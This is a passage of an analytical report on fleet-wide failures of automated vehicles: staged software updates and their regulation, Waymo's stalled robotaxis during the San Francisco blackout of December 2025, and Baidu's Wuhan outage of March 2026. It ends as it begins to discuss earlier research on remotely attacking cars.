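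The total mileage needed to reveal the fault does not depend on how many cars are driving. On average it takes one event, whether 40 cars have the update or 4,000. Releasing the update to a small group first reduces the number of events after that. If the company takes a day to understand what has happened and stop the cars, 4,000 cars will have about six more events in that time, while 40 cars have about a 6% chance of even one.

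Few companies would wait 50 days for every release. They can get most of the benefit sooner by widening the group in steps. The last two columns of this table give the chance that the company has seen at least one event by the end of each stage, for a common fault and a rare one:

| Updated cars | Days | Total miles so far | One event per 100,000 miles | One event per 10 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
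| 40 | 5 | 30,000 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 5 more | 330,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 4,000 | 1 more | 930,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

An update with a rare fault that killed someone every 10 million miles would be about eight times as deadly as human driving in the United States, yet it would have a 97% chance of getting through the first two stages without a death. Engineers therefore have to look for more common warning signs, such as hard braking and near misses, though some faults may not produce any.

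The Tesla and Jeep faults were common enough that a staged release would probably have caught them. Tesla received 39 reports from 11,728 cars in two days. At that rate, a first group of 1,000 cars would have had about a 96% chance of producing at least one report by the end of Monday. The true chance is probably higher, because Tesla switched off the faulty warnings on Sunday, which would have reduced the number of reports. For Jeep, NHTSA received 200 complaints from at most 24,238 cars in about four days. At that rate, a first group of 500 would have produced roughly four complaints, with a 98% chance of at least one. This estimate may be too high, because news coverage may have prompted some of the complaints, but a driver who loses power on a motorway will usually tell someone. If each company had updated a small group first and waited a few days, it would very likely have spared most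 of the owners.

Delaying an update does harm when the update fixes a dangerous fault. Suppose a fault in the old software causes one dangerous event per 100,000 miles, and the company tests the fix on 40 cars for 50 days. Meanwhile, the other 3,960 cars will drive about 30 million miles on the old software and have about 300 dangerous events. The company has to weigh the known harm of the old version against the unknown harm of the new one, and if the defect is serious, it should probably release the fix quickly.

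All of this assumes that events happen at random. Many faults appear only on a certain date, in a certain place or in certain weather, so only miles driven in those conditions can reveal them. Forty cars could drive through a dry summer without producing any evidence about how a release behaves in deep water. The fault in Waymo's school-bus release went undetected during its gradual rollout for the same reason.

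Makers can reduce the problem by choosing the first cars from several cities and climates, though this reveals weather-related faults only if the relevant weather occurs during the rollout. A fault triggered by a particular date appears in every updated car at once, so if the rollout finishes before that date, the whole fleet fails together. Engineers have to find that sort of fault before release, for example by setting the clock forward on a test bench. Staging also doesn't protect against an attacker with a stolen signing key, who has no reason to update only a few cars first.

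### What the rules require, and what they leave open

The main international rule on vehicle updates is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It entered into force in January 2021. In Europe it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to SecureWorld. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind it. There, makers certify their own cars, and regulators act when a defect appears.

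The regulation works mainly by checking how a maker handles updates in general. The maker needs a software update management system and a certificate for it, which lasts up to three years. To get one, the maker must show the approval authority, among other things, that it has a process to:

- identify the vehicles that an update is for, and confirm before release that it suits their hardware and software
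- find out which other systems depend on the system it is updating
- assess whether the update could affect anything the car needs for safe, continued operation
- protect updates against tampering, and verify and validate the software

For each update, the maker must also record the update's purpose, the functions it may affect and confirmation that it passed its tests. If the update changes something the authority approved, the maker may need an extension of the approval. The authority tests a vehicle of each type to check that the maker has done what it documented, as UNECE sets out, but does not test every release.

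Other requirements concern the car, which must protect the authenticity of updates. The owner must be able to learn what an update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and whether it succeeded. If installing an update while the car is moving might be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation. Slides by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021) add that the car must have enough power to finish the update and be able to recover if the update fails.

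Jeep's update would have tested the second and third items on the list above. Its engineers would have had to ask whether new modem software could affect the hybrid system. That is the right question, but a maker with a sound process can still get the answer wrong. The duty to recover from a failed update would not have helped Jeep or Tesla, because it covers updates that fail or stop halfway. Their updates installed correctly and then made the cars malfunction.

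ISO 24089, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, describes the work of updating software in more detail. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, calls it the closest standard to the UN regulation. It covers the organisation, the project, the servers, the vehicle and the update package, and ends with the "campaign", in which the maker prepares, carries out and completes the update across its vehicles. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* lists verification, validation and approval for release among the steps for a package. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

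The UN regulation requires a maker to know which vehicles an update is for, but sets no limit on how many it may update at once. ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), probably sets no limit either, because it does not prescribe specific technologies or solutions. The UN regulation covers only cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles, and ISO 24089 covers only road vehicles, so a maker of humanoids or delivery robots can update its whole fleet without following either.

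A fixed cap on how many cars can get an update first would probably do more harm than good. Waymo restricted every affected car on the day of the San Antonio flood, and a rule that made it start with 40 would have left the rest exposed to the next storm. A better rule might require companies to release ordinary updates in stages, exempt urgent repairs, and require a way to cancel updates that cars have downloaded but not installed. The exemption would be risky because engineers write urgent repairs in a hurry; Tesla, for example, had one night to test its correction.

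## San Francisco, December 2025: a power cut stops Waymo's cars

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could cross junctions with unlit signals on their own, but they sometimes sent requests to remote assistance staff to confirm that it was safe. By evening, requests were arriving faster than the staff could answer them.

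### From the first dark signals to the suspension

The times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. One is by Waymo (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
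| --- | --- |
| From noon | Some traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to let more crews through |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start phoning its hotline for first responders |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote assistance rise well above normal and answers slow down |
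| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near Natoma Street; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers phone about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue; one is still on hold at 5:53 |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about robotaxis reach their peak |

Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to the hotline. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo's executives instead and got through almost immediately. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and got one only after the mayor sent a text.

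Waymo says its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours. City records cast doubt on that account, since firefighters were moving a Waymo car at about 2:20 p.m. and dispatchers were phoning the company from about 3 p.m. One blocked fire crew is weak evidence of a fleet-wide problem, but if Waymo had treated those calls as a warning, it would have had about two hours to prepare. Waymo told the hearing that it did not stop sooner because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were too optimistic.

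It is hard to say how much of the disorder was Waymo's fault. SFMTA found 42 separate reports about robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 concerned cars blocking public transport, and one bus or tram waited 41 minutes. But the large majority of that day's emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, and human drivers also caused disorder at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

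The power cut that stopped the cars also raised calls to the fire department to 58% above an average day, because power cuts trap people in lifts and set off alarms. Each blocked street was more serious than usual because more fire engines and ambulances were out on the same streets.

### Fifteen hundred stops, not fifteen hundred cars

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 of its cars drove there during those hours, so they averaged nearly two stops each, though some may have had none and others several. Many accounts of the evening, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* and one from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops.

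The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these events, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA counts at least 63 of these manual retrievals, while a Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 and first responders made two. The city has records of first responders moving cars in at least four incidents, and it thinks the true number is higher because crews in an emergency put other work ahead of paperwork.

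Waymo rightly points out that the 1,593 stops include some with ordinary causes, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. But the count leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes, and a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. The city asked for the length and location of each stop, which would settle much of the argument, but Waymo treats those data as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company at first refused to give even the total, calling it a trade secret at a CPUC conference on 9 January.

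Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* instead emphasizes that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, about 77% of the crossings would have gone ahead without one. But the 7,000 crossings include those made in the afternoon, when assistants were still answering promptly. The share of cars that got stuck was probably much higher after 5 p.m., when the ambulance was trying to get through.

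### How the questions outran the staff

When a signal is dark, Waymo's cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then goes in order of arrival. In some cases a car also sends a request to remote assistance and waits for a reply. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On an ordinary day, a car pauses for a few seconds while a person looks at its cameras, which causes little disruption.

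The real queue cannot be reconstructed from public figures, because they do not include how often cars request help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies replied to questions from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often its assistants intervene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The ratio may have been different in December.

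The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road, each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving, and 50 assistants take one minute per answer. If all the cars were moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can handle. The queue therefore grows until only 500 cars are moving and sending 50 requests a minute, which the staff can just handle. The other 500 are standing still, waiting for answers. Each car drives for 10 minutes, waits for 10, and then drives again.

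More generally, let N be the number of cars, T the minutes a car drives between requests, c the number of assistants and s the minutes each answer takes. The staff are overloaded if T is less than Ns/c − s, which is 19 minutes here. In that case:

Share of cars moving = cT/(Ns)

| Driving time between requests | Cars standing still | Length of each stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | about 16 | 1 minute |
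| 30 minutes | about 32 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 500 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 750 | 15 minutes |

At one request per car per hour, almost no car waits for an assistant, and the 16 stopped cars are those whose requests are being handled. Raising the rate to two an hour stops another 16 cars, and raising it from two to six stops nearly 470 more. An operator who watched only the number of stopped cars would see almost nothing wrong until all the assistants were busy, and then the number would rise quickly. If all 1,000 cars suddenly began to need an answer every 10 minutes, about 315 would be stopped after 10 minutes and about 475 after half an hour. Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge at about 5 p.m.

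The example assumes that an answer always frees a car, which isn't always true on a real street. Photographs from that evening show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A car in such a line can receive its answer and still be unable to move because the car in front has not received one. The president of the local firefighters' union said that if the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. He suggests that someone may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat every car as a separate case.

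Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have problems. He is right about the suspension. In the invented example, taking half the cars off the road would nearly end the queue, whereas keeping them all on the road would require at least 91 assistants instead of 50.

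His division between operations and software is less convincing, because the rule that produced the questions was in the cars' software. Halving the number of questions would have helped as much as halving the number of cars. The rule was sensible for one car at one broken signal but became dangerous when a power cut made hundreds of cars apply it at once.

### The dispute over whether stopping is safe

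Waymo presents the waiting as caution, since a stopped car will not drive into a junction at the wrong moment. It also says the main cause of the city's gridlock was the size of the power cut, with so many signals out. Stopping was probably the safer choice for the people in the car and those right beside it. Neither filing mentions a crash or an injury caused by the stopped cars, but neither reports what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

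Smith objects to what the industry counts as a safe stop. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition", and he has argued for four years that the definition should include minimum requirements for a stop to qualify. Without them, a company can say that a car stopped in a live lane has reached its safe state.

The floor would also affect how a system is classified. A level 4 system must handle problems itself within the conditions it is built for, while a level 3 system can hand the driving back to a human. Smith reasons that a car is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while it waits for advice. If it just pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label, even though a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to take over.

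A strict floor could cause the collisions that stopping is meant to avoid, because a car that needs guidance at a junction may have no free kerb to pull over to and would be pushed to keep moving. The floor could instead allow some stops in a lane, but require the car to look for a place to pull over before it sends its query, and count any longer stop in a lane as a failure to be reported and reduced. This would cause little disruption on a normal day, and it would matter a great deal when hundreds of cars send the same query.

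Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. "You would have thousands of robotaxis blocking the road," he told Fortune. That number is too high for December 2025, because 829 cars entered the affected area and Waymo's whole fleet, spread over several metropolitan areas, was a little over 2,500. It is more plausible with the planned 20,000 cars.

An earthquake could also damage the mobile network, and then assistants could not help the cars, however many were working. Baidu's cars in Wuhan stopped after losing their connection three months after the San Francisco power cut. SFMTA points to the city's history of fires since the 1906 earthquake and to the gas leaks and broken roads that would follow another. Stopped cars could then block fire engines and residents trying to leave. Human drivers would block roads too, and some would abandon their cars, but a driver who is still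 in the car can respond to a shouting firefighter without asking anyone for permission.

### What Waymo and the state changed

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests its cars make. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context so they can cross dark signals with fewer requests. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so the company can react sooner. These are the two most useful changes for the queue described above, because the request rate gives the earliest warning and is the easiest thing to lower.

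The company also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a way to rank operational problems by urgency, SFCTA reports. It would not say at the March hearing how many extra people it had hired for surges, and it would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, which the fire and emergency departments had recommended. City supervisors could press for answers but could not require anything, because the state regulates robotaxis.

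The state's most substantial step came on 28 April 2026, when the California DMV, which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists these among the requirements and powers:

- Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds.
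- When local emergency officials close off an area electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
- Remote staff must meet standards for licensing and training.
- Companies must report cars that become immobilised.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, or where and in what weather its cars drive, when public safety requires it.

Some of these rules were coming anyway, because a 2024 state law already required the 30-second response by July 2026. They would have only partly helped on Grant Avenue. The dispatcher would have reached a person quickly, but the city had sent Waymo two messages to avoid the area, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., and the car was still there at 5:43. A car that is boxed in or waiting in a queue for advice cannot leave when ordered to. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car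 even when firefighters reach them.

The DMV's summary also mentions no minimum number of assistants per car. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, had both proposed that companies with fleets above a certain size meet extra permit requirements to show they could handle a large-scale failure. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Cummings also wanted the federal government to require backup remote staff. San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city. The power to cap a fleet is useful, but a regulator will probably use it after a failure, while a staffing test would have to happen beforehand.

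### The Fourth of July as a test

Half a year after the blackout, on 4 July 2026, a large crowd came to see fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in and around the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, and that crews had to tow some of them, but nobody was hurt. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* reports that more than 30 of the cars blocked the show's only parking area for hours. City shuttle buses were trapped behind stopped cars.

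Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and drained some cars' batteries (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). That explanation is plausible, and Waymo did not create the crowd. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, notes that more people came than the city had expected, many of them in their own cars. Uber's letter blaming Waymo deserves some suspicion, because the two companies compete for riders. Still, a human driver with a low battery would normally have left or avoided the fireworks altogether.

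The Fourth of July tested whether Waymo could see trouble building, keep its cars out of it and remove them before they blocked the road, which were the things Koopman had criticised. Conditions were easier than in December, since the date of the fireworks had been known for months, the power was on and far fewer cars got stuck. The evening did not test the blackout repair, because the reports do not mention dark signals and nothing suggests that a backlog of requests caused the jam. Waymo's cars would quite possibly cope much better now with the same power cut. On this evidence, the company had fixed the particular cause of the December failure but made much less progress on anticipating and preventing jams in general.

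Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including the NBA All-Star weekend and football World Cup matches. This is relevant because events without traffic problems rarely make the news. Waymo's reply is also consistent with the recalls, which mostly concerned unusual scenes. By the November storms, Waymo was at least willing to withdraw cars early.

The mayor, who had long promoted robotaxis, wrote to the state's transportation secretary in mid-July. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that he asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies and wanted companies to prove they were ready for large crowds before deploying. On 28 July he stood beside Congressman Kevin Mullin, who proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from obstructing first responders and backing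 up junctions, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

The CPUC approved a large expansion of Waymo's service on 14 August. Its staff had asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams and its plans for communicating with riders. San Diego's public transport agency, citing the San Francisco blackout, had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets the protest aside as outside the scope of the review, because the DMV is responsible for the safety of driverless cars on public roads. The staff had to decide only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing requirements, so the approval is not evidence that Waymo could handle another blackout.

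At the start of 2026, the commission asked Waymo how many of its cars had stopped and why. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published on 4 September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, airports and other administrative matters, but has no section on stoppages or emergency plans.

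## Wuhan, March 2026: Baidu's cars lose their connection

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, a city in central China. Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as they were programmed to do in that situation, though Baidu does not appear to have confirmed this.

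### Two hours on the ring roads

Reports began to reach the police at 8:57 p.m., a time that *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) attributes to Wuhan's traffic police. The article is on a website about oddities, so it is not the best source. *萝卜快跑“趴窝”三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (新浪网, 2026), on the Chinese portal Sina, gives 8 p.m. as the time the cars stopped. That time may be rounded. If it is exact, the cars stood on busy roads for almost an hour before anyone phoned the police.

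Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said in a video that the fault had affected at least 100 cars. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives a range of 80 to 100 and says they stopped on the second and third ring roads and other main roads. Sina's article also lists two large bridges. Much of the disruption came from where the cars stopped. Apollo Go's service area in Wuhan is about 3,000 square kilometres, so 100 stopped cars spread evenly over it would be one for every 30 square kilometres, and most drivers would never have come across one. But on an elevated expressway, a single stopped car can hold up everyone behind it.

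Some passengers got help much faster than others. Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road, told Jiemian News that customer service did not answer repeated calls. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car said there was a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, and the trip, normally 20 minutes, took nearly two hours, as Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Another passenger got through on the SOS button within about 20 seconds, was told of a network fault, opened the door and walked away. A third pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, then phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

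The traffic officer said that the doors could be opened but that some passengers did not dare get out into heavy traffic. Spooky writes that some passengers could not open the doors, but this contradicts the officer and no other source supports it. Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure* reports that, according to police, passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. Videos show other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, and Phoenix mentions several such collisions, but there seems to be no official count.

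### What the police established and what others inferred

Officials have said little about the cause. Wuhan's traffic police made a preliminary judgement that a "system failure" had stopped the cars, and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, an official at the city's transport bureau promised that the findings would be made public, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial technology site. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. Baidu had still not explained the cause or its repairs by early September, and no official findings seem to have been published by December.

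The lost connection is therefore an inference, although a good one. Zhu Xichan, a professor of automotive engineering at Tongji University, said within a day or so that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. By July, Phoenix was reporting as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" and made them stop where they were. Phoenix named no source, so it may only have been repeating what Zhu and other analysts had guessed in April.

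The passengers' accounts are better evidence. Baidu blamed the network in a voice message, and its customer service staff did the same. Lu's car moved off the carriageway after the SOS system responded, which would be odd if its driving software had broken down. But another passenger's car moved jerkily as it set off, and after it stopped, its screen showed an abnormality in the driving system. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) also did not rule out a flaw in the system's algorithms.

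If the connection did fail, the fault was probably on Baidu's side. Passengers could phone the police and sometimes customer service, so the public mobile network was working at least in part, and none of the reports mentions other people in Wuhan losing their signal. But the fault could instead have been with the mobile carrier that served the cars.

Knowing how much of the fleet stopped would help to settle this, because a server failure should stop nearly every car on the road, whereas a local network failure should stop only the cars in one area. Baidu does not publish the size of its Wuhan fleet. The best guide is The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report, which says that the later safety review took "hundreds" of robotaxis off Wuhan's streets. If that means between 200 and 1,000, between a tenth and a half of the fleet stopped.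 Some of the other cars may have been parked or charging that evening, so a server failure would still be possible even if only half the fleet stopped.

### Why more staff would not have prevented it

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) treats Wuhan and San Francisco as examples of the same weakness, dependence on central cloud systems. Robotaxis blocked roads in both cities, but the causes were different. In San Francisco, a power cut outside Waymo's control started the problem. The cars could still reach Waymo's staff, and more assistants or fewer requests for help would have kept most of them moving.

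In Wuhan, the common cause was apparently inside Baidu's own system. Having more remote assistants does not help when a car cannot send them its question. The cars also stopped almost together, so Baidu did not have the hour or so of warning that Waymo had while its queue was growing. Baidu presumably could not order the cars to pull over either, because the order would have had to travel over the failed connection.

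Staff ran short after the cars halted, when passengers began calling for help. More people on the phones would have shortened the waits and perhaps got some cars off the expressways sooner, but they could not have prevented the halt.

Sina's article defends the cars on the grounds that they followed their safety logic and stopped, and did not go out of control. That is a reasonable defence of one car that loses its connection on a quiet street. But every car in Wuhan had the same response, and the stopped cars blocked the roads. TechNode's analysts suggest that the designers may not have considered how a "safe stop" affects traffic when a large part of a fleet performs it together.

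Baidu's record would have given little warning of the failure on 31 March. Apollo Go had run driverless rides in Wuhan for about 1,300 days, since August 2022, and nothing on that scale seems to have happened before. Several of its cars stopped and caused a jam in July 2024, and a map fault made it suspend service that August. Those incidents were signs that the cars shared parts that could fail.

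### What a car should do without a connection

Zhu thinks a car in this situation should leave the expressway, park at the roadside, tell its passengers to get out and contact the operator once it is somewhere safe. This seems feasible. Most such systems use the cloud for map updates, dispatching and extra computing in complex scenes, according to Sina's article, but a car can usually do without all three for the few minutes it takes to find an exit.

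The main options are these:

| When the connection fails, the car | What it needs on board | What happens if 100 cars do it together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops where it is | Very little | They block lanes at once, and passengers may be afraid to get out |
| Pulls over to the edge of the road | A way to recognise a safe edge | It works on many streets, but not on bridges without a shoulder |
| Leaves the fast road and parks | A stored map of exits and stopping places | Most clear the road within minutes, though some exits may get crowded |
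| Finishes the trip | The same map, and luck with any new road closures | Traffic keeps moving, but nobody can monitor the cars or call them back |

The third option looks best for an expressway, because the risk of driving a short distance without a connection is small. If 100 cars each drove for five minutes at 40 km/h to find a place to park, they would cover about 330 kilometres (roughly 200 miles) in total. Even if they had 100 times as many deaths per mile as US drivers, the chance of a death would be about 1 in 4,000. There is a real argument for stopping at once, since nobody can warn a disconnected car about a closure or tell it that it is making a mistake. But in Wuhan, stopping left cars standing on ring roads at night, where other drivers ran into them.

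Some disconnected cars would still stop in the road because they met a situation they could not handle. If 5% of them got stuck this way before reaching a parking place, the police would have to deal with five cars instead of 100. The failures would also be less correlated, because whether a car got stuck would depend on the streets around it.

A car also has to decide when to treat the connection as lost, since every car drives through tunnels and dead spots. The simplest method is a timer that starts when messages stop arriving. Suppose that ordinary gaps last 20 seconds on average and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so that long gaps are rare. Then:

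Chance that a gap lasts longer than t seconds = e^(−t/20)

With a two-minute limit, only about one gap in 400 would set off the fallback, so the timer would nearly eliminate needless stops. It would do almost nothing in a server failure unless the cars used the two minutes to get off the fast road. All the timers would start and run out together, and a fleet programmed to stop in its lane would still block the roads, only two minutes later.

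The help button needs a fallback too. It is not clear whether the SOS calls in Wuhan failed because too many people were calling or because they depended on the same faulty system. Either way, a car could store instructions for its passengers and route emergency calls separately from the rest of its data. It should also park where people can get out safely, since unlocked doors did little to help passengers on an elevated expressway.

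Local fallback also helps when the server itself is the danger. If a company suspects that an intruder is sending commands to its cars, it may want to cut the connection, which it can do quickly only if the cars can park without it. But a car does not start its fallback while its connection seems normal, so local fallback alone does not protect against a faulty update or a false command that the car accepts.

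### The permit freeze and the slow return

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that Apollo Go had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. Later reports agree, although Jiemian News had been told that the service was running again. On 14 April, the ministries responsible for industry, public security and transport met and ordered nationwide self-inspections, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Xinhua mentions only "recent safety events", but Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) connects the order to Wuhan.

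The freeze on new permits is less certain. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), another Bloomberg report, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and the ministries did not respond to its questions. Bloomberg's sources later said that the industry review ended in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again by late July. According to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026), the first of these permits covered only tests, and each city had to do its own safety review beforehand.

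If the reports are right, a fault at one company held back the whole industry for about three months. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally, so the freeze limited growth without taking working cars off the road. That seems sensible, because regulators did not know whether other companies' cars would also stop in their lanes after losing a connection, and every new car would have added to the number that might.

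*趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes rows of Apollo Go cars standing under covers in Wuhan car parks. By late June, the service was back to normal in Shenzhen, Chongqing and some other cities, but not in Wuhan. Cars reappeared on Wuhan's roads in July, some with safety drivers, and from early August people could hail them in three mostly suburban districts. In one of these, customers waited a long time without getting a car.

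The recovery was still incomplete in late November. City authorities said Apollo Go was running road tests in Wuhan's economic development zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial pilots, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). It is hard to tell from their statement how many paying passengers the cars were carrying.

Since 18 August, Baidu's terms have listed network failures, communication interruptions, hacking and power failures as known risks, which passengers accept when they order a ride. Baidu is at least candid about its cars' dependence on a connection, but other drivers who get stuck behind a stopped robotaxi have not accepted these risks.

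### The new Chinese standard

The most lasting response may be GB 44721—2026, a mandatory national standard on safety requirements for automated driving systems. China began work on it in 2025 and closed the public consultation on 13 April 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026) records. The Wuhan incident therefore did not prompt the standard, though it may have influenced the final wording.

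王 reports that the version officials completed on 16 June and submitted for approval allows an operator to use remote assistance, but the system should not rely on it to do the driving. It also requires the car's own system to carry out a reasonable control strategy, such as a safe stop, if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

The authorities approved the final standard on 30 July 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a state broadcaster's report based on an industry ministry announcement. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles that can drive themselves under some or most conditions. Their automated driving systems must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The ministry's summary also mentions requirements for when a car must begin its minimal risk strategy and how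 it must carry it out, but does not mention remote assistance.

Whether these rules would have prevented the Wuhan stoppage depends on what counts as a safe stop. If the lost-connection theory is right, Baidu's cars used their own systems to stop where they were, and a company could argue that this satisfies the June wording. 王 takes the clause to mean that a car should slow down and pull over, which would have kept many lanes open. The general requirement could also help, since a competent driver would not stop in the middle of a ring road because their phone lost its signal.

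Inspectors could check this fairly easily. The standard requires tests on tracks, on public roads and in simulation, as well as a review of the company's safety documents. Testing one car is enough to expose the main problem with a lost connection, though it would not have revealed Waymo's queue in San Francisco. Testers can cut the car's link on an expressway and see where it stops, and the rest of the fleet will probably do the same. They would need a larger exercise to find out whether anyone answers when 100 passengers press the SOS button.

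## The Jeep hack of 2015 and the car alarms of 2026

As far as anyone knows, the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan were accidents. Someone who wanted to cause one deliberately would need a flaw that many cars share and a way to reach those cars. Two studies of human-driven cars, published eleven years apart, show how much such an attack depends on being able to reach the cars.

### Reaching a Jeep from another city

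In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego interfered with a car's engine and brakes by sending messages on its internal network. Critics replied that anyone with physical access to a car could cut a cable. A year later, the same groups broke into a car remotely, but they did not name the model or publish the details. After two other researchers attacked a Toyota Prius through a physical connection, Toyota said it focused on preventing wireless attacks and believed its systems were secure.

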